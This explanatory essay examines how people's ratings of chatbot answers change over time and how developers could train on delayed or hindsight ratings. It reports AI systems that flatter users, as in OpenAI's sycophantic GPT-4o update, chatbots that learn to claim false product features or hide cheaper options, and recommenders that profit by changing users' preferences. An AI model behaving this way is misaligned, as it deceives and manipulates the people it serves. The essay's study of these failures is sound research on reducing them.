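| Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Yes | 44 hours on average | Whatever they had checked or tried | Trust lower, relevance mixed but mostly lower |
| Si and colleagues | Same ideas, separately recruited reviewers | Months | How the experiments turned out | AI ideas much lower, human ideas slightly lower overall |
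| Sharma and colleagues | No, different conversations | Unknown | Sometimes, what happened after they acted | Lower where users expressed regret, higher where they held false beliefs |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Same people, but they did not re-rate the advice | 2 to 3 weeks | How their lives had gone since | Most had followed the advice, with no lasting gain in well-being |
| Becker and colleagues | Same people, judging AI's overall effect | Until the end of the study | Their own experience of the work | Nearly as optimistic as before, and still wrong |
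| *Bloom* | Same people, probably not the same advice | Until the end of the study | Their own experience of the app | "Actionable" ratings lower with and without AI |
| *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* | Yes | Within one interview | How the messages were produced | AI-written messages slightly lower |
| *LLMs as Oracles* | Same kind of choice, different question | None | Nothing | More choices of the retrained model's answers |

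Nobody can calculate an excess reversal rate from these results.

The length of the wait explains little of the difference between the studies. People re-ranked health messages within a single interview, while METR's developers kept nearly all their optimism until the end of the trial. It seems to matter more whether people learn something that plainly contradicts what they believed. The estate agent's colleague said that a policy no longer existed, and the failed experiments showed that certain methods did not work. A developer who finishes a piece of code with AI's help gets no such evidence, because they never see the same task done without it.

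Some outputs are much easier to reassess than others. A user can discover that a hotel price was wrong by trying to book the room, but to discover that career advice made no difference, they would need to know how things would have gone without it. Researchers can supply missing facts, as Liang and colleagues did when they told people the truth about a product after a chatbot had advised them to buy it.

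## Training models on later judgments

People seem to revise their ratings most when they learn how an output turned out, so a developer might do better to train on ratings people give afterward. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew a model it had trained partly on quick approvals.

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it had decided the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The update was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honest or useful answers. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

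OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to revise how it collects feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but didn't explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

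Quick approvals also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users tried the new model before the launch and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. A trial is unlikely to catch a fault if it relies on the same kind of rating that rewarded the fault in training.

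The episode doesn't show that individual users changed their minds. OpenAI has not published later ratings from the people who liked the update, and those who objected to it may have been different people. The company also changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data.

### Rating an answer after a simulated outcome

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and it means letting people act on bad advice to learn that it was bad. Liang and colleagues proposed simulating the outcomes instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). They used it in shopping experiments.

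1. A customer who needs a particular feature talks to a shop's chatbot. The chatbot can see a table of product features that the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of three products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model acting as a "world model" simulates what happens next, such as whether the product turns out to have the feature.
4. A rater who knows the outcomes compares two such visits, to different shops, and picks the one with the better service.
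5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices in the usual way, either with a reward model or with direct preference optimization.

Leaving out the third step gives ordinary RLHF. The researchers used a single large model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the customer, the world model and the rater. For each kind of task, they collected 10,000 comparisons to train two much smaller chatbots.

They also defined a "true utility", which measures how well the customer did regardless of how the customer felt. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. If the product has the feature, then

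true utility = price of the cheapest product with the feature / price paid

In one example, two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. A shopper who needs 8K gets a utility of 1 from buying the cheaper one and 0.77 from buying the more expensive one.

In this example, the shopper wants an 8K TV, but none of the three sets has 8K. The star ratings are invented, but the utilities follow the definition.

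| | Chatbot claims that two sets are 8K | Chatbot admits that none is |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper's decision | Buys one | Buys nothing |
| Rating on the spot | 5 stars | 3 stars |
| Outcome | A 4K television | No television, no money spent |
| Rating after the outcome | 1 star | 3 stars |
| True utility | −1 | 0 |

The chatbot learns to make the false claim if it is trained on the first row of ratings, and to tell the truth if it is trained on the second, even though the honest answer never makes the shopper especially happy.

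### Why false hopes stop paying

In ordinary RLHF, a false claim can raise the rating because the rater has to predict how the advice will turn out. In RLHS, the rater already knows the simulated outcome. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's prompt so that the chatbot's claims can't change whether the television is 8K. A false claim can still change which television the shopper buys, but the purchase then turns out badly, which lowers the chatbot's rating.

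Liang and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the future a rater has to see. It assumes that the outcome has a value at every time step, somewhere between a fixed minimum and maximum, and that each step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. The rater sees N steps after the conversation and chooses between two outcomes according to a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a number β describes how consistently the rater picks the better one. If RA and RB are the full values of the two outcomes, including the parts the rater hasn't seen, then

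P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(RA − RB + error)))

where the error is no larger, in either direction, than

γ^(N+1) × (maximum − minimum) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.9, so a whole outcome is worth at most 10. The error is at most 9 with no hindsight, 1.1 with 20 steps of hindsight, and 0.05 with 50. A rater who sees enough steps will therefore choose almost as if they had seen the whole outcome.

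The theorem proves less than the experiments might suggest. It treats ordinary RLHF as the case where the rater ignores the future (N = 0), but the shopper does think about the future and has false beliefs about it. The argument that hindsight removes the reward for deception depends on the chatbot's words not influencing the simulated outcome, which the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also assumes that the rater has no outcome bias and that the rater's preferences don't change.

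### Results with simulated customers and real people

In the simulations, training on immediate ratings made customers more satisfied but left them worse off. The table shows results for the chatbot based on Llama-2-7B. PPO is the standard algorithm for training a model against a reward model. Satisfaction is scored from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
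| PPO, ratings after the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Direct preference optimization, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimization, ratings after the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means that customers would have been much better off buying nothing, yet they gave the chatbot nearly perfect ratings. PPO, in which the chatbot keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores, caused more harm than direct preference optimization, which uses a fixed set of comparisons.

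The same pattern appeared when the chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. The effects also spread beyond the training task. On a set of tests for invented information, a model scored 0.44 before this training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings of shopping advice, and 0.50 after training on hindsight ratings.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each of them one of ten shopping tasks. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on hindsight ratings. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

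| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the immediate ratings could not have told the two chatbots apart. After the outcome, the first chatbot's average fell by more than a point, to below the middle of the scale. The second group also rated twice and its average hardly moved, so asking people twice does not explain the fall. However, good news about the second group's purchases might have hidden a small decline.

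This is the most direct evidence that approvals of misleading answers drop sharply once people learn the truth. But the researchers report averages, so we can't tell how many individuals reversed. Participants didn't spend their own money, and the typical participant finished the study in just under five minutes. The chatbots' answers were written in advance, so the comparison between chatbots depends more on the ten scenarios than on the 200 participants. Participants gave the second rating in hindsight but without a delay, so the study doesn't show how waiting a week would affect their ratings.

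The researchers also checked whether Llama-3.1-70B was a fair substitute for human raters. In ten further scenarios, each judged by 30 people, the model always preferred the same shop as the majority. With only ten scenarios, though, a model that agreed with the majority 80% of the time would still match every verdict about once in nine attempts.

### What simulated outcomes leave out

RLHS gives raters information but doesn't help them reflect. The participants who lowered their ratings had no extra time and no prompt to reconsider what they wanted from a television. If someone approves of an answer because it is funny, or because it takes their side in an argument, seeing a simulated outcome may not give them a reason to reconsider.

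A rater also learns only what the outcome reveals. In the main experiments, customers found out about the product they had bought but not about the others. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which both a $950 model and a $770 model had. After training on hindsight ratings, the chatbot said that only the $950 model met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the outcome looked fine, but the utility was only 0.81 because the chatbot had concealed the cheaper option. Raters could penalize false claims about the purchased product, but they couldn't tell when the chatbot had hidden a better alternative. The researchers also tried showing raters the details of all three products, which would have exposed the problem.

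The simulator can be wrong too. Liang and colleagues argue that its mistakes do no special harm, because the chatbot's answer has no influence on them and so training doesn't reward the chatbot for distorting them. This is right about deception, and it explains why even the chatbot's own model worked fairly well as a simulator. But a consistent error still teaches the chatbot something false. If the simulator wrongly treats a herbal remedy as a cure for insomnia, every simulated patient who takes it will sleep well, raters will approve, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it.

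The problem is worse when the chatbot and the simulator are wrong about the same thing, because the rating then reinforces the chatbot's existing mistake. Televisions are an easy case because the outcome depends on a short table of features, but no such table exists for the effects of a medical treatment or a business plan. The researchers acknowledge that situations with many stages would need more elaborate simulations.

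Many outputs have no clear outcome. A condolence letter may comfort someone who never mentions it, and no later event proves that a summary of a political dispute was fair. For these, a simulator would have to invent the reader's later opinion, which is what the developer wanted to find out.

### Predicting slow outcomes from early signals

Other outcomes are clear but take a long time to appear. A person who takes a chatbot's advice about a mortgage may not know for years whether it was good, and by then the developer will have replaced the model. Companies that run recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts each user sees, have a similar problem. They want to know whether a change will keep people using the service six months later, but most of their experiments last no more than a few weeks.

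One solution is to predict the slow outcome from several early signals. In *The Surrogate Index*, the economists Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) applied this to a job-training experiment in California. They showed that employment during the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller.

To apply the method to a chatbot, a developer would start with past users whose early signals and later judgments are both on record, and fit a formula that predicts the judgments from the signals. Suppose the formula for the share of users who still approve of the advice after six months is

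predicted approval = 0.10 + 0.50 × (share still following the advice after a week) + 0.20 × (share rating it favourably after a week)

The developer now gives half of a new group of users an old chatbot and half a new one, and waits a week.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Still following the advice | 60% | 50% |
| Favourable rating | 70% | 80% |
| Predicted approval after six months | 54% | 51% |

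The new chatbot gets better ratings but has a worse predicted outcome because, in the past data, sticking with the advice was a stronger sign of later approval than ratings were.

The key assumption, surrogacy, is that the early signals capture everything about the chatbot that affects the later outcome. Suppose the new chatbot also discourages people from getting a second opinion, and this lowers approval after six months by a further five percentage points without changing either signal. The real decline is then eight points, and the formula misses five of them. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out two further assumptions. The first is that nothing hidden influences both which version a person gets and how the person does, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the signals predict the outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the old data.

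Early signals can also predict an outcome without causing it. Trusting people might rate advice favourably after a week and still approve of it six months later because they are trusting. A chatbot that raised everyone's early ratings through flattery would then not raise later approval, although the formula would predict an improvement. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how such hidden factors can cause a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

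The paradox seems to be uncommon in practice. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, most of whom thought effects seldom change direction over time. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision on launching a feature would have been the same after two weeks of testing as after two months. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that the extra experiments a company can run with shorter tests are probably worth more than the reliability of longer tests.

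The exceptions are the cases that most resemble flattery. Facebook stopped penalizing low-quality posts, such as clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube made "trashy" or tabloid-style videos less prominent. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. If chatbots are similar, quick approvals will usually agree with later judgments and will fail mainly for answers that are appealing but poor.

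This comparison may not be reliable. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce, and companies tend to run only certain experiments long enough to see a reversal. The platforms also measured continued use, which is a poor substitute for continued approval because someone can open an app every day for a year and wish they didn't.

Training on a predicted outcome is also riskier than using it to compare two finished products. One workshop participant described a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about activity on day 60. A training algorithm searches for such shortcuts far more thoroughly than a product team does, so a developer would have to keep checking the predictions against real long-term results.

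Checking can also show that the extra effort is worthwhile. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared rules for deciding which customers to target. A formula based on early signals recovered the effect on 18-month revenue from one month of data. Choosing customers to maximize short-term revenue was not detectably better than the company's existing practice.

Another method skips the prediction and has the algorithm add up rewards over a longer period. Suppose ordinary videos get 5 minutes of attention a day, while clickbait gets 8 minutes on the first day and 3 minutes on every later day because the viewer is disillusioned. An algorithm that counts one day favors clickbait by 8 minutes to 5, and one that counts two days still favors it by 11 to 10. One that counts three days favors ordinary videos by 15 to 14. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write in *AI Alignment with Changing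 and Influenceable Reward Functions* that YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason. But they also show that counting more days can reward something worse than clickbait.

### Changing the person who will judge

Carroll and colleagues imagine a user called Bob who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob would rate the first recommendation −100 before he changes and each later one +100 afterwards, while leaving him alone is worth 0. If the system adds up the ratings he gives at each step, the total is −100 after one recommendation, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans for at least three steps does best by converting him.

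Rewarding the system only on Bob's later judgment makes this worse. Once converted, Bob approves of everything that happened, including the first recommendation, so the system is rewarded for converting him even if it plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues say that an objective based on people's final judgments gives a system "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier objections no longer count.

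A serious objection to training on later approval is that people may approve because the assistant has changed what they want. Someone who asks for help with eating healthily might end up happier with an assistant that soothes their worries and orders takeaway, and might sincerely approve a month later. The same objection applies to OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, since people whose wants have changed in this way can stay satisfied for a long time.

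RLHS has the same problem. Suppose the chatbot admits that a television is only 4K but persuades the shopper that nobody can see the difference between 4K and a higher resolution. The shopper buys it and gives the chatbot five stars, both right after the conversation and after confirming that the television is 4K. Learning the outcome doesn't reveal the influence, because the chatbot changed the shopper's requirement, not their belief about the product. Whether this was manipulation or good advice depends on whether the shopper would have seen a difference.

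Using the earlier judgment instead doesn't solve the problem. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer collects his ratings, a system that acts on those ratings will keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. In another of the paper's examples, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his present ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, however unhappy he becomes.

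Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these.

| Whose judgment counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing the person pays if the system plans far enough ahead |
| The person at the end | Changing the person can pay even over one step |
| The person at the start | The system holds people to wants they might have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI can't help anyone improve on that |
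| Every version of the person | The system often has to do nothing |

The last of these lets the system act only if every version of the person it could produce considers the result at least as good as having no system. Nothing the system could show Bob passes this test, because he disagrees with his converted self. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either reward some undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. They add that the structure of a case may not determine which influence is bad. The numbers in Bob's story would also fit a person who dreads exercise, starts because of an app, and comes to love it.

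### Limits on influence

The objection also applies to existing methods. Carroll and colleagues group ordinary RLHF with objectives based on final judgments, because people compare answers after reading them, when any flattery or confident tone has already influenced them. A developer who rejects later ratings for this reason is left with earlier ones that have the same weakness, so the practical question is whether a delay reduces or increases this influence.

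Training on later judgments would probably reduce the reward for persuasion without removing it. If 40% of a persuasive effect remains after a month, a rating given then rewards that persuasion much less than an immediate one would. But training would then favour whatever kinds of persuasion last, and a lasting change in someone's values is more worrying than a passing one.

Much also depends on what the model can do between the two ratings. Training on later ratings of single answers can reward a model only for what one answer does to a person, while training on months of conversation with a rating at the end can reward it for the effects of everything it said in between. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system can't learn a form of influence that takes longer than the period it trains over, although some harmful influence, such as clickbait, works in a single step. Collecting late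 ratings of individual answers therefore seems safer than rewarding a model for a person's satisfaction after a long relationship with it.

Developers can also ask people the model has not influenced, but this helps only with matters of fact, such as the television's resolution. It does not help developers decide whether the shopper was right to stop caring about resolution.

Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal uses later approval as one of several limits on how a system may pursue a person's well-being, which the system has to estimate. Under this limit, called "reflective endorsement", the person should not strongly prefer, looking back from the end of some period, that things had gone differently. This limit alone would allow Bob's conversion, so Kanwal and Tran add several more. The system must not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate, and it may change their preferences only so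 much and so fast.

To measure the change in preferences, they compare people who use the system with how the same people would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, or a human tutor in the case of education. If d(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the limits are

d(0) + d(1) + … + d(T) ≤ B, and d(t) < δ at every step

Suppose a chatbot lowers how much shoppers care about 8K by 10 points on a 100-point scale. If the drop stays at 10 points for four weeks, it uses 40 points of the total allowance B, compared with 17 if it fades from 10 to 4, 2 and 1 over those weeks. The rule therefore restricts lasting influence most, which delayed ratings would otherwise reward.

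These limits distinguish between cases that later approval can't tell apart. If the chatbot falsely told the shopper that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K, it made the shopper's beliefs less accurate and broke a rule, even if the shopper remains satisfied. If the claim was true, the shopper's change of mind only counts towards the allowance.

The allowance counts good influence as well as bad, so a strict limit would prevent both. A student who comes to love mathematics through a chatbot has changed at least as much as Bob. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of minimal intervention is wrong for some people, such as those whose existing preferences come from addiction. They leave open how to choose the baseline, how large the allowance should be and how to find out what a person endorses. They also have not tested the proposal on people. They suggest that requirements should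 grow with a system's influence, so a chatbot that answers one question about televisions would need far fewer safeguards than a companion that someone talks to every day.

Gebreegziabher and colleagues also expect people to revise their preferences as they experience the consequences of an AI system's advice. A developer who keeps both the early and later ratings can at least notice when people now approve of something they once objected to, and ask what changed their minds before training on the later ratings.

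## How to add delayed re-rating to preference data

A developer can find out whether people's preferences last by repeating only some of the comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a small subset would already be informative, though they leave open how small it can be. The size needed depends on the purpose. Several thousand repeated comparisons can show whether persuasion or haste causes extra reversals, and about as many can correct an average over a much larger dataset, but they can't correct individual labels that nobody rated again.

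### A protocol

1. Before collecting any ratings, decide at random which raters see a persuasive version of an answer or work to a tight deadline, and which see a plain version and have plenty of time. Comparisons of the second kind are the controls.
2. Write down what will count as a reversal, including what to do when a rater moves to "about the same".
3. After the first ratings, draw a random subsample of comparisons to repeat, whichever answer the rater chose.
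4. Assign each comparison at random to a delay, such as a day, a week or a month, and assign each rater at random to one of three groups.
5. Show the same rater the same two answers among some new comparisons. Hide the earlier choice and reverse the order of the answers.
6. Ask the first group simply to choose again. Give the second group a prompt to reconsider, and give the third new information, such as a fact-check of both answers.

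The random draw guards against regression to the mean, which would make preferences seem to weaken if the developer repeated only the strongest ones.

Reversing the order of the answers on the repeat shows when raters pick an answer because of its position. Suppose people pick the first answer regardless of content in 10% of comparisons, and their other choices are stable. Reversing the order changes 10% of choices, whereas keeping it changes none and makes the habit look like consistency. The order also needs to be reversed for the controls, so that the habit raises both reversal rates equally.

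The prompt shouldn't hint that the researchers expect a change. It could ask raters to look again at the main claims in each answer. For the same reason, whoever writes the fact-check shouldn't know which answer the rater chose. If raters saw a warning the first time, all three groups should see it again, because people can forget why they doubted a message.

The controls also have to be as hard to judge as the persuasive answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people repeated slight preferences less consistently than strong ones. If persuasive answers appeared more often in comparisons where the preference was slight, raters would reverse more of those preferences even if the persuasion had no effect. Giving some raters a persuasive version and others a plain version of the same answer reduces this problem. A developer with only existing ratings can match comparisons on topic and strength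 of preference, but this is weaker evidence because persuasion may have strengthened some of the preferences.

### Excess reversal and sample size

With these controls, the excess reversal is a simple difference:

excess reversal = reversal rate with persuasion or haste − reversal rate in the controls

The table gives invented results for the three groups.

| Group | Persuasion or haste | Controls | Excess reversal |
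|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 36% | 32% | 4 points |
| Time and a prompt to reconsider | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| Time and new information | 52% | 36% | 16 points |

The fact-check causes some reversals in the controls too, because plain answers can also be wrong. Comparing the rows suggests that waiting accounts for 4 points and that, compared with waiting alone, reconsidering adds 4 and new information adds 12.

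How many comparisons would it take to establish such differences? For two reversal rates p1 and p2, the number needed in each arm (the treated comparisons or the controls) is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power). To tell 40% from 32%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4576 / 0.0064, or about 560 comparisons per arm. Three groups with two arms each would need 3,360 completed repeats.

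That many would also be enough to detect the 12-point difference between new information and waiting alone. But detecting the 4-point excess in the time-only group would take about 2,200 comparisons per arm, and showing that the prompt adds 4 points to the effect of waiting would take about 4,400, because the calculation involves four uncertain rates instead of two. A modest study can therefore measure how new information affects approvals, but it will probably be too small to separate the effect of further thought from that of the passage of time.

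The formula also assumes that comparisons are independent, although one careless rater can reverse many of them. If each rater judges m comparisons, and reversals by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, which raises the required number from 560 to about 1,090. With five comparisons per rater, the factor is 1.2, and about 670 are enough. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports the same kind of increase in real data. Accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the budget needed for a significant result, and on one dataset of safety ratings the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

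### When a fall in ratings cancels out

A developer who finds that ratings fall over time might expect to need new training labels. For pairwise training this isn't necessarily so. If every answer's score falls by the same amount d, then

(rA − d) − (rB − d) = rA − rB

If reflection lowered people's scores for both answers by the same amount, they would choose between the answers as before, because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the gap between the scores. The developer would therefore train the same model from early or late choices. But the share of users giving a thumbs up could fall a lot, because a thumbs up depends on whether an answer's score passes a fixed threshold.

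People's preference between two answers changes only if one answer loses more approval than the other. Suppose a flattering answer scores 2 and a plain one scores 1, so that about 73% of people prefer the flattering one. If the flattering answer's score later falls by 1.5 points and the plain answer's by 0.3, the scores become 0.5 and 0.7, and only 45% prefer the flattering answer. So the developer needs to know whether flattering, confident or long answers lose more approval than others.

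Counting reversals in each direction shows whether preferences shifted systematically or just varied at random. Suppose raters choose between a longer and a shorter answer in 1,000 comparisons. They pick the longer one 600 times at first and 520 times a month later. The drop of 80 could come from 200 changes from long to short and 120 from short to long. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, an imbalance this large would occur less than once in 100,000 studies. Regression to the mean can't explain it either, since nobody selected the comparisons by their first result. If the 320 reversals had split evenly, the overall preference for length would not have changed.

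Developers usually compare answers to the same request, so anything that lowers the ratings of all answers on a topic equally also cancels out. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require answers to share a request, and argues that comparing answers to different requests can produce clearer preferences. But such comparisons would lose some of the protection against these shifts. For example, if people later rate travel advice lower but not limericks, a comparison between the two would change even if both answers were equally good of their kind.

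### Correcting a large dataset from a small sample

Once a developer knows that delay changes some preferences, a small re-rated sample can correct an estimate for the whole dataset. Survey researchers call this double sampling. They take a cheap measurement of everything and an expensive one of a random part, then use the part to find out how far off the cheap measurement is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, adapted the idea to predictions from machine learning. Their estimate of an average is

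mean prediction over all items + mean of (true value − prediction) over the re-rated items

For preference data, the simplest prediction of a later choice is the first choice. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons between a more flattering and a less flattering answer, and raters chose the more flattering one 60% of the time. The developer later has raters repeat a random 5,000 of these comparisons. In this sample, raters chose the more flattering answer 61% of the time at first and 51% later, a drop of 10 points. Subtracting this drop from the original 60% gives an estimate that raters would choose the more flattering answer 50% of the time if they repeated the whole dataset.

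If N is the number of predictions, n is the number of re-rated items, σ²f is the variance of the predictions and σ²e is the variance of their errors, Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance of the estimate as

σ²f / N + σ²e / n

This is exact when the two sets of items are separate, and very close here because the re-rated sample is a small part of the whole. If 32% of the 5,000 choices changed, σ²e is 0.31 and σ²f is 0.24. The variance is 0.0000024 + 0.000062, so the margin of error is about 1.6 points. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, so collecting another 100,000 first ratings would hardly reduce it.

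There is an awkward result here, though. The 5,000 later choices on their own give an estimate of 51% with a margin of 1.4 points, so adding the other 95,000 comparisons has made the estimate less precise. The reason is that first choices predict later ones badly. *PPI++* (2023) describes this problem and solves it by giving the predictions a weight λ between using them fully and ignoring them:

mean later choice in the sample + λ × (mean first choice overall − mean first choice in the sample)

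The best weight in this example is about 0.36.

| Method | Share choosing flattery | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| First choices only | 60% | 0.3 points |
| Later choices only | 51% | 1.4 points |
| Full correction | 50% | 1.6 points |
| Weighted correction | 50.6% | 1.3 points |

The first row gives the most precise estimate of later preferences, but it is off by about nine points. The weighted correction is the best of the others, though only slightly better than ignoring the first choices.

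Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that predictions reduce the number of expensive labels a developer needs by about R² × 100%, where R² is the squared correlation between the predictions and the true values. In the example, R² is 0.13, so predicting from the first choices saves about 13% of the re-rating. A model that also uses the text of the answers could do better, but inconsistency in the later choices limits the savings. If people report their settled preference 80% of the time and the two answers are equally popular, even a perfect prediction of that preference has an R² of only 0.36. Labels this noisy can't yield the savings of half or more that are possible in some medical applications.

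The correction also works for comparing two chatbots. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive the same rule for comparing translation systems, using the correlation between differences in scores. In their data, testing both systems on the same inputs was generally more efficient. A developer who wants to know which of two chatbots people prefer a month later should therefore give both the same requests.

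A simple random sample is the safest way to choose which comparisons to repeat, but it may contain few of the answers that matter most. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons involve medical advice. The developer could repeat 2,000 of these and 3,000 of the rest, then count each repeated medical comparison 5 times and each of the others 30 times to restore the original proportions. This weighting works only if every comparison has some chance of being selected.

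Many recent methods make such a selection by tossing a weighted coin for each item, which in this example could easily produce 4,870 or 5,130 repeats instead of 5,000. Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, show that an older method with a fixed sample size is at least as precise in large samples, and more precise when the predictions are systematically off. They also warn that a simple random sample can be more precise than both if the selection relies on very bad predictions.

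### Putting the correction into training

An average is enough for an audit, but a developer who wants a better model has to change the training. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, put the same correction into direct preference optimization. They worked with image generators and used another AI model's preferences as the cheap labels and people's preferences as the expensive ones. With first and later choices in those roles, the quantity that training minimizes would be

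average loss on first choices, over everything + average of (loss on later choice − loss on first choice), over the re-rated comparisons

If the developer picks the comparisons to re-rate at random, this loss equals, on average, the loss from re-rating everything, no matter how poor the first choices are. Pham and colleagues used a quarter of the human labels and got results close to those of full human labelling.

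A sample of 5% would make the method much less stable. The formula amounts to giving each re-rated comparison a new target:

first label + (N / n) × (later label − first label)

If 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons are re-rated, N / n is 20, and a comparison labeled 1 at first and 0 later gets a target of 1 − 20 = −19. When the model is undecided between two answers, this target pushes it about 39 times as hard as an ordinary label. In the example, 1,600 comparisons would have such targets, perhaps mostly because raters are ordinarily inconsistent. These errors cancel in an average, but a large model can memorize them individually. It may be safer to use the sample to estimate how much approval flattering or long answers lose over time, and adjust the reward model's scores accordingly. That relies on the developer having thought of the right features.

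The developer also shouldn't use the same re-rated comparisons both to train a predictor of later choices and to measure its errors. The predictor will fit those comparisons unusually well, so its errors will look smaller than they are and the correction will shrink towards zero. Pham and colleagues call this reuse "double-dipping", and *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) examines the same problem in survey sampling. One solution is to split the 5,000 in half, train a predictor on each half, and measure each predictor's errors on the half it wasn't trained on.

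### What to do with the second label

| Use of the second label | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first | Raters who learned something relevant | Luck, or influence between the two ratings |
| Average the two | Raters who learned nothing new | Both ratings share the same error |
| Down-weight or drop unstable comparisons | Comparisons where people have no real preference | Losing contested questions |
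| Audit only | Small random samples | The training data keep their faults |

Replacing first labels with second ratings does very little when raters have re-rated only a small sample. In the flattery example, replacing 5,000 first labels would lower the share of labels favouring flattery from 60% to 59.5%, although the second ratings show that the real share a month later is near 50%. To get the full benefit, the developer has to apply that result to the other 95,000 labels.

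When a rater reverses their preference, averaging the two ratings gives the comparison a label of 0.5, which pulls the two answers' scores together. The comparison stays in the data as evidence that the answers are close. Averaging is the natural choice when the rater has learned nothing between the two ratings, as it is with repeated guesses of a number.

For down-weighting, developers can use many methods designed for unreliable labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) lists several, including softening every label by the expected error rate, correcting the loss for wrong labels, and filtering out uncertain examples. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a loss meant to produce the same model that accurate labels would have.

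Many of these methods treat errors as random, and this can make persuasion worse. If raters report the opposite of their real preference with probability e, and a share q of the recorded choices favour flattery, then the real share is

(q − e) / (1 − 2e)

With q = 0.6 and e = 0.2, this comes to 67%. A developer who treated the 32% reversal rate as random error would conclude that people like flattery more than they did in the first ratings, when the figure in the later ratings is about 51%. Random error moves measured preferences towards an even split, so correcting for it moves them away from one. Persuasion moves them towards the persuasive answer, so the developer has to check the direction of the reversals before choosing a method.

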